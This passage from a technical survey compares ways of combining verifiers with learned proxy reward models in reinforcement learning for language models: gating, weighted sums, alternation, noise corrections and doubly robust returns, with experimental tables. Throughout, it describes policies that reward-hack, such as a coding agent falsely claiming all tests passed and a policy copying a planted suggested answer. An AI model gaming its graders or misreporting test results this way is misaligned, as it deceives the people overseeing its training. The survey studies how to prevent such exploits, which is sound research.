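| Verifier alone | 37.4% |
| Sum, weight 0.2 on the verifier | 36.0% |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the verifier | 37.5% |
| Sum, weight 0.8 on the verifier | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to giving the verifier strict priority. But by their own argument, a sum with a weight of 0.8 also ranks every correct response above every wrong one, and it scored 2.6 points lower than G3PO. The spacing of the advantages may explain this difference. In a group of eight, G3PO sets the advantages of responses next to each other in the ranking 0.57 apart, even when they have the same verdict, so the proxy has more influence than in the sum. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference could also be chance.

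G3PO did not stop the policy from exploiting the proxy. When Pronesti and colleagues trained three times longer, the average proxy score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and responses became almost twice as long, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With an equal-weight sum, the proxy score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

A gate also carries the verifier's mistakes fully into the reward. If the tests wrongly reject a correct patch, that patch ranks below every accepted patch, however high its proxy score. In a weighted sum, a high proxy score could partly offset the error.

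### A combined reward for coding agents

Shum and colleagues combined test results with the score $s$ from SWE-RM, their YES-or-NO grader:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass,}\\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail,}\\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish.}\end{cases}$$

For finished attempts, this reward is an equal-weight sum of the two scores. It is also a gate whose bands just touch, equivalent to $\alpha + \beta = 1$. A passing patch never ranks below a failing one, but their rewards can be nearly equal. For example, a passing patch with a proxy score of 0.02 gets a reward of 1.02, while a failing patch with a proxy score of 0.98 gets 0.98. The bands for unfinished and failing attempts overlap, so an unfinished attempt can outrank a finished one that fails.

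A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent trained with the combined reward fixed 54.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the same model trained on test results alone. The difference is only 15 bugs out of 500, but the agent trained with the combined reward also scored higher on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
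|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated proxy | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

With SWE-RM alone, the agent improved quickly at first but levelled off at a lower performance than with the combined reward. Shum and colleagues suggest that errors in the unverified scores limited its improvement.

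The last row is a control with a worse proxy, trained on 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000. Shum and colleagues describe this proxy as the agent's only source of feedback, so the control shows how much harm a bad proxy does by itself. It doesn't show whether test results would have limited that harm in a combined reward, which a developer adding a proxy to a working test suite would want to know.

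### When every response in a group fails

A gate keeps wrong responses from outranking correct ones, but if every response in the group is wrong, the proxy alone determines the ranking. If the agent fixes a bug in 1% of its attempts, 85% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no passing patch.

A narrow band may keep the proxy's influence small in these groups, depending on the training algorithm. Suppose four patches fail, and the proxy gives a high score to the one with the false claim and the same low score to the other three. With HERO's bands, the patch with the false claim gets a reward of $\alpha$ and the others get $-\alpha$ each.

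| Group of four | RLOO advantage of the top patch | GRPO advantage of the top patch |
|---|---|---|
| One patch passes, tests only | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| All fail, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.10 | 1.73 |
| All fail, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 0.01 | 1.73 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the band, so the band's width cancels out. The false claim gets the same advantage as a real fix would in a group with three failures. Li, Woo and colleagues identify the same problem in weighted sums. When a group has no correct response, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on the second reward, however small that weight is.

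HERO's rescaling adds to the problem because it stretches the proxy's scores to fill the band. Even if the scores of four failing patches differ only by a little noise, the highest still gets $\alpha$ and the lowest $-\alpha$.

The coding and mathematics studies above differ in how exposed they are. Shum and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation, so SWE-RM has full influence whenever all sixteen attempts fail. They made such groups rarer by removing bugs that were too hard. G3PO has no band, and its advantages range from −2 to 2 even if every response is wrong. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy alone drives these updates.

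Tao and colleagues do not say whether their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. HERO multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a common factor, which is larger when the proxy's scores vary more, and this division would cancel the factor. Removing the factor lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 69.4, which suggests that the runs did not divide. But the difference is about ten problems out of 250, so it could be chance.

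Some evidence suggests that these groups can be useful as well as risky. Tao and colleagues found that ranking the rejected responses helped more than ranking the accepted ones. Letting the proxy rank only the rejected responses raised the score on hard-to-verify problems from 62.2 to 68.4. One likely reason is that some rejected answers were correct, and a good proxy can rank these above the real mistakes. In the threshold test described earlier, a version of the same checking program rejected nearly a third of correct answers.

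*VeriGate* (2026) uses the proxy only in groups where the verifier provides no learning signal. In groups with both correct and wrong responses, the verifier can correct habits that the policy picked up from the proxy. The resulting policy exploited the proxy much less than a policy trained on the proxy alone, whose proxy score rose quickly while its accuracy hardly changed.

That correction is weakest on problems where the verifier almost never accepts an answer. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to nearly zero. The main results list 79.6% on MATH500 for this set-up, presumably from a checkpoint before the collapse. HERO's results on the same problems may also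 come from an early checkpoint, in which case they don't show whether the gate would have prevented a later collapse.

The verifier gives all wrong responses the same grade, so it can't be used to check how well the proxy ranks them. Tao and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.79 within groups that contain both correct and wrong responses, but this measures how well the proxy separates correct responses from wrong ones. Checking how well it ranks the wrong ones requires a finer measure, such as the share of tests passed or an expert's ranking.

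The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as RLOO does. The band's width then limits how much reward an exploit can add. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, an exploit that moves a response from the bottom of its band to the top adds 0.1, so it raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of success by less than ten percentage points. Leaving out the division is not enough if the weight is badly chosen. Li, Woo and colleagues also trained with equal weights and no division, and both models still collapsed. Their main comparison has no run with a small bonus and no division, which would have tested the remedy directly.

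A stricter remedy is to give failures no credit from the proxy. Li, Woo and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which with one extra reward is

$$R = v\,\frac{1 + \lambda p}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the setting in their runs, every failure scores 0 and every success scores between 0.5 and 1. With TAG and the bonus for negative answers, the two models solved 49.4% and 63.2% of problems, about the same as with correctness alone. But the policy again learns nothing from groups in which every response fails. For code, Masud and colleagues likewise recommend that any reward for learned preferences depend on passing the tests.

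TAG gives a correct response at least half of the maximum reward, whatever its proxy score. Under a plain product, $v \times p$, a correct response with a proxy score of zero earns nothing. In another experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and shorter than 200 tokens. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to guess without any working and solved 14.2% of problems, compared with 45.3% under TAG.

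Multiplying the two scores can still be better than adding them if the verifier is easier to fool than the reward model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the verdict by the score of a discriminator, a model that learns to recognise responses that differ from human demonstrations. On one coding task, the policy easily found ways to cheat the verifier, but the discriminator could detect them. Multiplying the scores removed the reward for cheating, whereas adding them left part of it. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference.

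### Alternating between graders

With alternation, the verifier grades every response in one update out of $k$, and the proxy grades all the others. If the policy changes little over $k$ updates, the average gradient is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_{\text{verifier}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\nabla_{\text{proxy}},$$

so alternation has roughly the same bias as a weighted sum with $w = 1/k$. Its advantage over substitution is that every response in a group has the same grader, so differences in scale between the two never enter a comparison.

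Egashira and colleagues tested two schedules in their arithmetic experiments, using a perfectly accurate verifier. With one verified update in every ten, models that would otherwise have plateaued kept improving, though more slowly, towards the level they reached with correct grades. With the "python" error, training still collapsed on this schedule, but more slowly. A verified update every two steps prevented the collapse.

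In the earlier example with 96,000 medical responses, using Claude for one update in ten and Gemma for the rest would cost about $1,320. Using Claude for every second update, the schedule that prevented the worst failure, would save the least. It would cost about $6,420, half the price of using Claude throughout.

Even when alternation worked, the policy usually kept using the trigger, and the flawed grader's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The break-even formula does not account for this if the true loss is assumed to be fixed, because a policy can keep the proxy gain and reduce the loss by finding a version of the exploit that does no damage.

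Once every response contained the trigger, the flawed grader gave them all a 1, so the policy learned only from the verified updates. It still had to generate responses for the other updates, which would waste most of the computing time for a slow coding agent.

A learned proxy might do more harm when it fails. The grader in these experiments gave only 0 or 1, so its scores became exactly equal once the policy had learned the trigger. A reward head might instead give scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and GRPO would scale these small differences up to advantages of the usual size. The proxy-graded updates would keep moving the policy towards whatever the reward head scores slightly higher. Rounding the scores to pass or fail, or not dividing by the group's standard deviation, would reduce this risk.

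## Correcting the proxy with a random sample of verified responses

Weighted sums, substitution and alternation all leave some of the proxy's error in the average reward, and the policy can exploit it. The trainer can instead estimate the error and subtract it, using either the proxy's overall error rates or the errors found by verifying a random sample of responses during training. Using overall error rates is simpler, but it does not address exploits.

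### Correcting by error rates

When the proxy's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, its average 0/1 grade is $\text{FPR} + J\,r$, as shown earlier. Solving for the true grade $r$ gives a corrected grade:

$$r^{\text{corr}} = \frac{\hat r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, $J$ is 0.7, so an accepted response gets 9/7 and a rejected one gets −1/7. A correct response averages $0.8 \times 9/7 - 0.2 \times 1/7 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.1 \times 9/7 - 0.9 \times 1/7 = 0$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted this formula from supervised learning with mislabelled examples.

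The correction does less than it appears to, because the trainer also subtracts the group mean:

$$r_i^{\text{corr}} - \bar r^{\text{corr}} = \frac{\hat r_i - \bar{\hat r}}{J}.$$

The false-positive rate cancels, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Because the KL penalty is not rescaled, this gives the same update as keeping the original rewards, multiplying the step size by $1/J$ and multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $J$. With an optimiser such as Adam, which largely normalises the size of the gradient, the main effect is the weaker KL penalty.

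To estimate the error rates of three reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues took a fifth of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted how often each one was wrong. They then trained small models with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the programming problems came from APPS.

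| Policy and reward model | FPR | FNR | $J$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM (maths) | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, AceMath-7B (maths) | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM (maths) | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AceMath-7B (maths) | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
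| Qwen3 0.6B, RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose in every row. But the algebra above implies that a run with uncorrected rewards, a smaller $\beta$ and a larger step size should do equally well, and the main experiments don't include such a run.

The correction also does not remove the variance that random errors add. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped correct grades at known rates, with a $J$ of 0.7, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 39.5% on competition mathematics without the correction and 45.2% with it, compared with 52.2% for clean grades. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models with injected errors and increasing numbers of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more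 compute, although more samples should in theory close it.

#### Standard GRPO

In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the factor $1/J$, so the corrected grades give exactly the same advantages as the uncorrected ones. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true grades' standard deviation. They also tested the correction with the ordinary division, where it should have no effect.

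| Reward model | Uncorrected | Rates corrected | Rates and standard deviation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

In the first row, a change that should have had no effect lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Unless the implementations differed in some other way, chance alone can move these results by more than the full method's 2.7-point gain.

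The estimated standard deviation is also unreliable in small groups. With a false-positive rate of 0.2, a false-negative rate of 0.1 and one accepted response out of eight, the formula gives an impossible variance of −0.09. The algorithm replaces negative values with a small positive floor. Dividing by the square root of that floor can make the accepted response's advantage very large, even though a grader with these error rates would accept one or two of eight wrong responses on average.

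#### A correction that needs one error rate

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the formula above a *backward* correction and add a *forward* one that requires only the false-negative rate (FNR). It reweights the responses so that the average update points in the right direction, for example by giving accepted responses a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1. A correct response then has an average weight of zero and a wrong one an average weight of $-J$. Giving wrong responses a weight of $-J$ produces the same average update as giving correct ones a weight of $J$, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

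Cai and colleagues report that the forward version learned faster and remained stable under heavier noise. They also estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based program rejected. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from these corrections with real verifiers.

#### Errors that depend on the response

All these methods assume that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, broke this assumption in the experiment described earlier by replacing reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. On the affected prompts, the checker accepts a mistake that the model often makes and rejects the correct answer. Multiplying the advantages by $1/J$ enlarges these harmful updates along with the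 good ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such labels even when it used the true error rates.

The same happens with exploits. The earlier coding agent's reward head accepted any attempt that claimed all tests passed, and at first it had a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a $J$ of 0.99. The corrected grade for such an attempt is $(1 - 0.01)/0.99 = 1$, the same as before the correction. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either group's corrections against errors that the policy can exploit.

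The measured rates may not apply to the policy's own responses. AceMath-7B had a false-positive rate of 2.0% on the reference answers that El Mansouri and colleagues altered. In the earlier threshold test, its false-positive rate was 18.1% at a threshold with a similar false-negative rate. The problems in that test were harder, but altered reference answers are probably also easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

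### The doubly robust return

A random sample of verified responses gives the trainer errors for individual responses instead of an overall rate. Let $g$ be the proxy's score for a response and $Y$ the verifier's grade. The trainer verifies the response with probability $p$, and $V$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. (In the previous section, $p$ stood for the proxy's score.) The *doubly robust return* is

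$$R = g + \frac{V\,(Y - g)}{p}.$$

The trainer scores every response with the proxy and, if a response is verified, adds the residual $Y - g$ divided by the verification rate $p$. At a rate of 5%, each residual is multiplied by twenty, because each verified response represents itself and nineteen similar responses that the trainer did not check.

To see that the average is right, hold the response fixed, so that $g$ and $Y$ are fixed and only $V$ is random. Since $V$ averages $p$,

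$$\mathbb{E}[R] = g + \frac{p\,(Y-g)}{p} = Y.$$

The proxy's score cancels, however wrong it is. The variance of $V$ is $p(1-p)$, so the variance of $R$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \frac{(Y-g)^2}{p^2}\;p(1-p) = \Big(\frac{1}{p} - 1\Big)(Y-g)^2.$$

Wang (2026) proves both results for this use in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*. The proxy's errors therefore affect the reward's noise but not its average. The table shows a good prediction and a confident mistake at $p = 0.05$.

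| Response | $R$ if not verified (95%) | $R$ if verified (5%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.9$, $Y = 1$ | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.44 |
| $g = 0.9$, $Y = 0$ | 0.9 | −17.1 | 0 | 3.92 |

The confident mistake gets a reward of $0.9 - 0.9/0.05 = -17.1$ when it is verified, which happens 5% of the time, and 0.9 otherwise, so its expected reward is zero.

The doubly robust return also removes the coding agent's incentive to make the false claim. Suppose the proxy gives a broken patch with the claim a score of 1, and the verifier gives it 0. At a 5% verification rate, substitution gives the patch an average reward of 0.95. The doubly robust return gives it 1 in nineteen cases out of twenty and −19 in the other, for an average of zero. This average equals the verifier's grade at any verification rate above zero, so there is no break-even weight to calculate.

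RLOO preserves this property because its baseline doesn't depend on the response it is applied to. But the correction works only on average over many groups, and single groups can be very uneven. Suppose the trainer verifies a random 5% of responses, and the proxy scores all eight responses in a group at 0.9. If one is verified and turns out to be wrong, its advantage is −18, and each of the other seven gets an advantage of 2.57, whether it is correct or not. At this rate, 66% of groups of eight contain no verified response, so the proxy alone determines their advantages.

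A handful of such returns also gives a poor estimate of the typical reward for a prompt. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng and colleagues make baselines less noisy by mixing the mean of the other responses to the prompt with the mean for the other prompts in the batch. They show that the best weight on the other prompts is approximately

$$\lambda = \frac{v}{v+s},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean of the other responses and $s$ is how much the true averages vary between prompts. Suppose the verifier's grades have a variance of 0.16 within a prompt, $s$ is 0.05, and the proxy's mean squared error is 0.05. With eight responses, $\lambda$ is 0.31 if the verifier grades everything and 0.76 with doubly robust returns at a 5% rate. Zeng and colleagues tested their baseline only with fully verified rewards, so its value here is a prediction from the formula.

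The doubly robust return comes from statistics. James Robins and colleagues developed estimators of this kind in 1994 for data with missing values, and Miroslav Dudík and colleagues used one in 2011 to evaluate decision rules from records that show only the outcome of the action someone actually took. In those settings, analysts often have to estimate $p$. If the real verification probability is $p'$, the return averages

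$$g + \frac{p'}{p}\,(Y-g),$$

which is right if $p = p'$ or if $g$ is right. This is why the method is called doubly robust. A trainer that chooses $p$ itself can rely on the first condition and doesn't need an accurate proxy. The same algebra can also estimate a finished model's average score from a few verified responses.

### When a bad proxy is worse than none

The trainer could use the random checks without a proxy by setting $g$ to zero. The reward is then $VY/p$, so at a 5% rate a correct response gets 20 if the trainer verifies it and 0 otherwise. This also averages $Y$. The doubly robust return adds a term that averages zero for any proxy:

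$$R = \frac{VY}{p} + g\Big(1 - \frac{V}{p}\Big).$$

The proxy is a *control variate*, a related quantity that the trainer uses to cancel noise without changing the average. The noise from partial verification is $1/p - 1$ times the proxy's mean squared error, the mean of $(Y-g)^2$ over all responses. With no proxy, $g = 0$ and that mean is the pass rate, because $Y^2$ is 1 for each response that passes. A proxy therefore adds more noise than it removes when its mean squared error is higher than the pass rate.

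A proxy can rank every response correctly and still fail this test. Suppose 20% of patches pass, and the proxy scores each passing patch at 0.9 and each failing patch at 0.6.

| Choice of $g$ | Mean squared error | Added variance at $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (no proxy) | 0.200 | 3.80 |
| Proxy's raw score | 0.290 | 5.51 |
| 0.2 for every response | 0.160 | 3.04 |
| 0.4 × the score | 0.128 | 2.43 |
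| (score − 0.6) / 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Using the raw score is worse than using no proxy because the score greatly overrates failures. Multiplying it by 0.4 makes it useful. The best multiplier is the mean of $Yg$ divided by the mean of $g^2$. It can't do worse than using no proxy, since a multiplier of zero removes the proxy entirely. Fitting a straight line to earlier verified responses also corrects the offset, and here it removes the error completely. Calibration matters a great deal for this correction, although it hardly matters to RLOO when the proxy supplies all the rewards. For example, a Bradley-Terry reward head that gives a passing patch a raw score of 7 would produce a return of −113 when the trainer verifies the patch.

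Hard tasks need an especially precise proxy. If only 2% of patches pass, a proxy that scores a tenth of the failing patches at 0.5 has a mean squared error of about 0.025, above the pass rate. The developer should scale down such a proxy's scores, possibly almost to zero.

### What breaks the guarantee

The proof covers the reward for a single response. Other parts of the training algorithm can undo the result it establishes, most directly GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses in a group of eight use an exploit ($g = 1$, $Y = 0$) and the other four are honest and correct ($g = 0.5$, $Y = 1$). The table shows how far the average exploiting response is ahead of the average honest one when 5% of responses are verified.

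| Verified responses in the group | Probability | Gap in $R$ | Gap after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| One exploiting response | 14% | −4.5 | −0.7 |
| One honest response | 14% | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Two or more | 6% | −7.4 | −1.0 |
| Average | | −1.0 | +1.1 |

The average gap is −1 without the division, the same as with full verification, but the division makes training favour the exploit. It enlarges the small differences in unverified groups and shrinks the large corrections in verified ones, which removes the effect of dividing by $p$. A developer who uses the doubly robust return should therefore use RLOO or another algorithm without this division.

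Limiting extreme rewards causes a similar problem. If the trainer clips returns at −5, the confident mistake in the earlier table averages $0.95 \times 0.9 - 0.05 \times 5 = 0.61$ instead of zero. PPO and GRPO usually clip the change in a token's probability, rather than the return, when they reuse a batch for several updates. Once the probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, the token contributes no more gradient. This limit is the same for an advantage of −18 as for one of −0.5, so a large correction can lose most of its effect. Wang notes that PPO's clipping, repeated passes and learned value estimates bias the update even with exact rewards. Making only one update per batch avoids the clipping, because the probabilities have not yet moved when the trainer computes the gradient.

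The trainer also has to compute $g$ before it fits the proxy to the new labels. If it updates the proxy first and the proxy memorises the verified grades, then $g = Y$ for verified responses, so the residual is zero and $R = Y$. For the others, $R = g$. This is the same as substitution and has the same bias. Wang's algorithm records the predictions before each update and uses the labels only to improve later predictions.

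Finally, the chance of verification must not depend on the outcome in a way the trainer can't see. Suppose the trainer sends 5% of patches to the test suite, but the tests crash on half of the broken ones and the trainer treats those patches as unverified. The real verification rate for broken patches is then 2.5%, so a broken patch that the reward model scores at 0.9 gets an average corrected reward of 0.45 instead of 0. Counting crashes as failures prevents this if the patch caused the crash. The trainer may deliberately verify some kinds of response more often than others, provided it divides each correction by the probability it used for that response.

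Even when all of this works, the return is an unbiased estimate only of the verifier's grade. If the verifier flips its verdicts at random with a known probability $\eta$, Wang replaces $Y$ with $(Y-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$, which is the error-rate correction from the start of this section. But training still rewards exploits that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Wang's arithmetic experiment

Wang's November 2026 paper tests the return on a task with a planted exploit. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, evaluates expressions with one to three operations. Each prompt includes a classmate's suggested answer, which is correct 30% of the time. The verifier is a program that checks the final number.

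Half of the proxy's score comes from a logistic probe on the frozen starting model, and the other half is a bonus for giving the classmate's answer. Wang used 4,096 verified responses to fit and test the probe, which had an AUC of 0.887 on the held-out responses. Always copying the classmate earns at least half of the maximum score but is correct only 30% of the time. The bonus is the same whether the classmate's answer is right or wrong, so collecting more proxy scores could not reveal the problem.

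Every run used RLOO for 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, for 25,600 responses in total. Besides the plain doubly robust return, Wang tested a version that verifies responses more often where the proxy seems less reliable, and another that also recalibrates the proxy on earlier verified responses. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Average accuracy is the mean over nine evaluations during training, so runs that learn faster score higher.

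| Reward | Responses verified | Final accuracy | Average accuracy | Answers matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 0.318 | 0.406 | 99.7% |
| Proxy only, 10 × KL penalty | 0 | 0.798 | 0.817 | 42.2% |
| *5% verified* | | | | |
| Substitution | 1,242 | 0.320 | 0.423 | 99.3% |
| Verified responses only, $VY/p$ | 1,288 | 0.975 | 0.901 | 31.7% |
| Doubly robust | 1,263 | 0.965 | 0.938 | 32.2% |
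| Doubly robust, targeted checks | 1,305 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 32.2% |
| Doubly robust, targeted and recalibrated | 1,288 | 0.981 | 0.949 | 31.4% |
| *20% verified* | | | | |
| Substitution | 5,145 | 0.448 | 0.637 | 85.3% |
| Verified responses only, $VY/p$ | 5,060 | 0.969 | 0.936 | 31.8% |
| Doubly robust | 5,141 | 0.986 | 0.953 | 31.8% |
| Doubly robust, targeted checks | 5,202 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 31.7% |
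| Doubly robust, targeted and recalibrated | 5,224 | 0.983 | 0.958 | 31.8% |
| *All verified* | 25,600 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 31.5% |

When trained on the proxy alone, the policy learned to copy the classmate almost every time. Its proxy score rose to 0.959 while its accuracy fell to 0.318. The planted bonus accounts for only about 0.5 of that score, so the probe, which is the learned half of the proxy, must have scored the copied answers at about 0.92 on average, although fewer than a third were correct. Training the policy had made the probe badly wrong as well.

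Substitution failed at verification rates of both 5% and 20%, as the break-even formula predicts. For a policy that answers nearly everything correctly, copying would raise the proxy's score by at least 0.30 and lower accuracy by 0.66, so the break-even weight is at least 0.31, which is above both rates. The doubly robust runs used about the same number of checks but ended level with full verification. At 5%, substitution reached 0.320 and the doubly robust return reached 0.965. This difference comes from dividing the residual by $p$.

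Final accuracy was also high (0.975) when Wang gave the policy no proxy score, verified 5% of responses, and gave the rest zero reward. Random checks with the right weights were therefore enough to prevent the exploit, and the proxy helped by speeding up learning. All three runs with targeted checks and recalibration had a higher average accuracy (0.946 to 0.951) than any of the three that used only verified responses (0.894 to 0.906). The differences in final accuracy among the corrected methods are too small to rank them with three seeds and 512 test responses per evaluation.

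The gain in speed shrinks once we count the 4,096 labels used to build the probe. With 5% of responses verified, the plain doubly robust return used 5,359 labels in total and averaged 0.938. Verifying 20% of responses and using only those used 5,060 labels, averaged 0.936, and needed no proxy. The recalibrated doubly robust return did better, averaging 0.949 with 5,384 labels. In a longer run, the setup labels would be a smaller share of the total, unless the developer had to keep relabelling responses to update the proxy.

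Wang's task was favourable in several ways. The model is small, the verifier is exact, and the starting policy already solved roughly 80% of the problems, so most checks find a correct response for the policy to learn from. If only 1% of responses were correct, verifying 5% of a batch of 128 would find a success about once every sixteen steps. The proxy could matter more in that case, but the pass-rate test shows that it would also have to be more accurate to help. The exploit was planted and easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles several subtle exploits that appear late in training.

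In another of Wang's experiments, agents in simulated tasks had to remember early clues and combine them to choose the right action. With two or more clues, agents trained on doubly robust returns performed at chance level, and so did agents trained with every outcome verified. Doubly robust returns estimate the verifier's grade, so they don't help when that grade is too weak a signal to learn from.

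### Predicting the grade when every response is verified

In *ABC*, Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (September 2026) use learned predictions as control variates for a different purpose, to reduce the noise that comes from assigning one grade to a long sequence of tokens, many of which had little effect on the result. Their method assumes that the verifier grades every response.

A second language model, the critic, makes two kinds of prediction. $\hat V(s)$ is the expected grade given the text so far, $s$. $\hat A(s,a)$ is how much choosing the next token $a$ would raise or lower that expectation, adjusted so that it averages zero over the policy's possible next tokens. If $G$ is the verifier's grade for the finished response, the gradient estimate for the token $a_0$ chosen after text $s_0$ is

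$$\Big(G - \hat V(s_0) - \sum_{t \ge 0} \hat A(s_t,a_t)\Big)\nabla \log \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \;+\; \sum_a \hat A(s_0,a)\,\nabla \pi(a \mid s_0).$$

The first term uses only the part of the grade that the critic did not predict. Subtracting the predicted effects of later tokens causes no bias, because those effects average zero whatever the current token is. Subtracting the current token's predicted effect would cause bias, so the second term adds it back, averaged exactly over all possible tokens. The doubly robust return also adds a prediction to a correction based on the real grade.

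In both methods, a bad prediction adds variance without changing the average. Pan and colleagues show that if the critic always predicts the final grade to within $\varepsilon$, the extra variance is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, just as the doubly robust return's variance is proportional to $(Y-g)^2$. In PPO, by contrast, the critic's errors can bias the gradient. Pan and colleagues' estimator is mathematically equivalent to an earlier one called TrajCV, but they add a way to train the critic to make these predictions.

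They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter critic. They made one policy update per batch, with no clipping, KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. After 100 updates of 8,192 responses each, the policies were competitive with ones trained with Dr. GRPO, which took substantially more updates.

ABC saves updates, but its critic was first trained on about 8.2 million graded responses, ten times as many as the policy produced during its own training. ABC therefore suits a cheap verifier, such as a program that compares final answers. With an expensive verifier, a trainer could in principle replace $G$ with the doubly robust return, since it has the same average, but the critic would still need far more labels than Wang's probe.

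## Choosing which responses to verify

A trainer with a fixed number of verifier calls can spread them evenly across responses or concentrate them on those the reward model probably misscored. Concentrating them can find more errors per call. But a response with no chance of being checked keeps its reward model score, and if that score is too high, the policy can learn to write more responses like it.

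In the earlier batch of 1,000 patches, 200 are correct. The proxy accepts 250 patches, 80 of them wrong, and rejects 750, 30 of them correct. Suppose the trainer can do at most 50 test runs.

| Rule | Errors found, on average | Errors it repairs | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform at random | 5.5 | Both kinds, in proportion | None out of reach, but it finds few |
| Only rejections | 2 | Correct responses that the proxy rejected | Every wrong acceptance, including exploits |
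| Only acceptances | 16 | Wrong responses that the proxy accepted | Every wrong rejection |
| Only uncertain cases | Depends on the scores | Close calls and unfamiliar responses | Confident errors of both kinds |
| In proportion to the expected residual | Depends on the estimates | Both kinds, the largest most often | None out of reach, but noisy where the estimate is too low |

With a larger budget, the trainer could check every rejection, which takes 750 runs and raises $J$ from 0.75 to 0.90. Checking every acceptance takes 250 runs and raises $J$ only to 0.85, but it is usually safer because a response that fools the proxy then gets no reward. The remaining errors are wrong rejections, which the policies in Egashira and colleagues' experiments learned to avoid.

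The number of patches each rule sends to the verifier changes as the agent improves. If the agent solved 80% of the bugs and the proxy's error rates stayed the same, the proxy would accept 700 patches and reject 300, so checking every acceptance would mean verifying nearly three times as many patches as before.

### Cascades that recheck rejections

A cascade uses a second grader only when the first gives certain verdicts. In mathematics, the first grader is often a program that compares final answers, and nearly all of its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs of this kind. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that one program had rejected. Two language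 models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake.

These rejections waste whole groups of responses. Early in one run by Xu, Li and colleagues, the program rejected every response for 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for 35%.

Both teams therefore added a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the program rejects. TinyV is fine-tuned to answer True or False. Huang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf reasoning model, then a version they fine-tuned to check answers. The two teams used different training problems and benchmarks, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

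| Policy | Second grader | Program alone | With second grader | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
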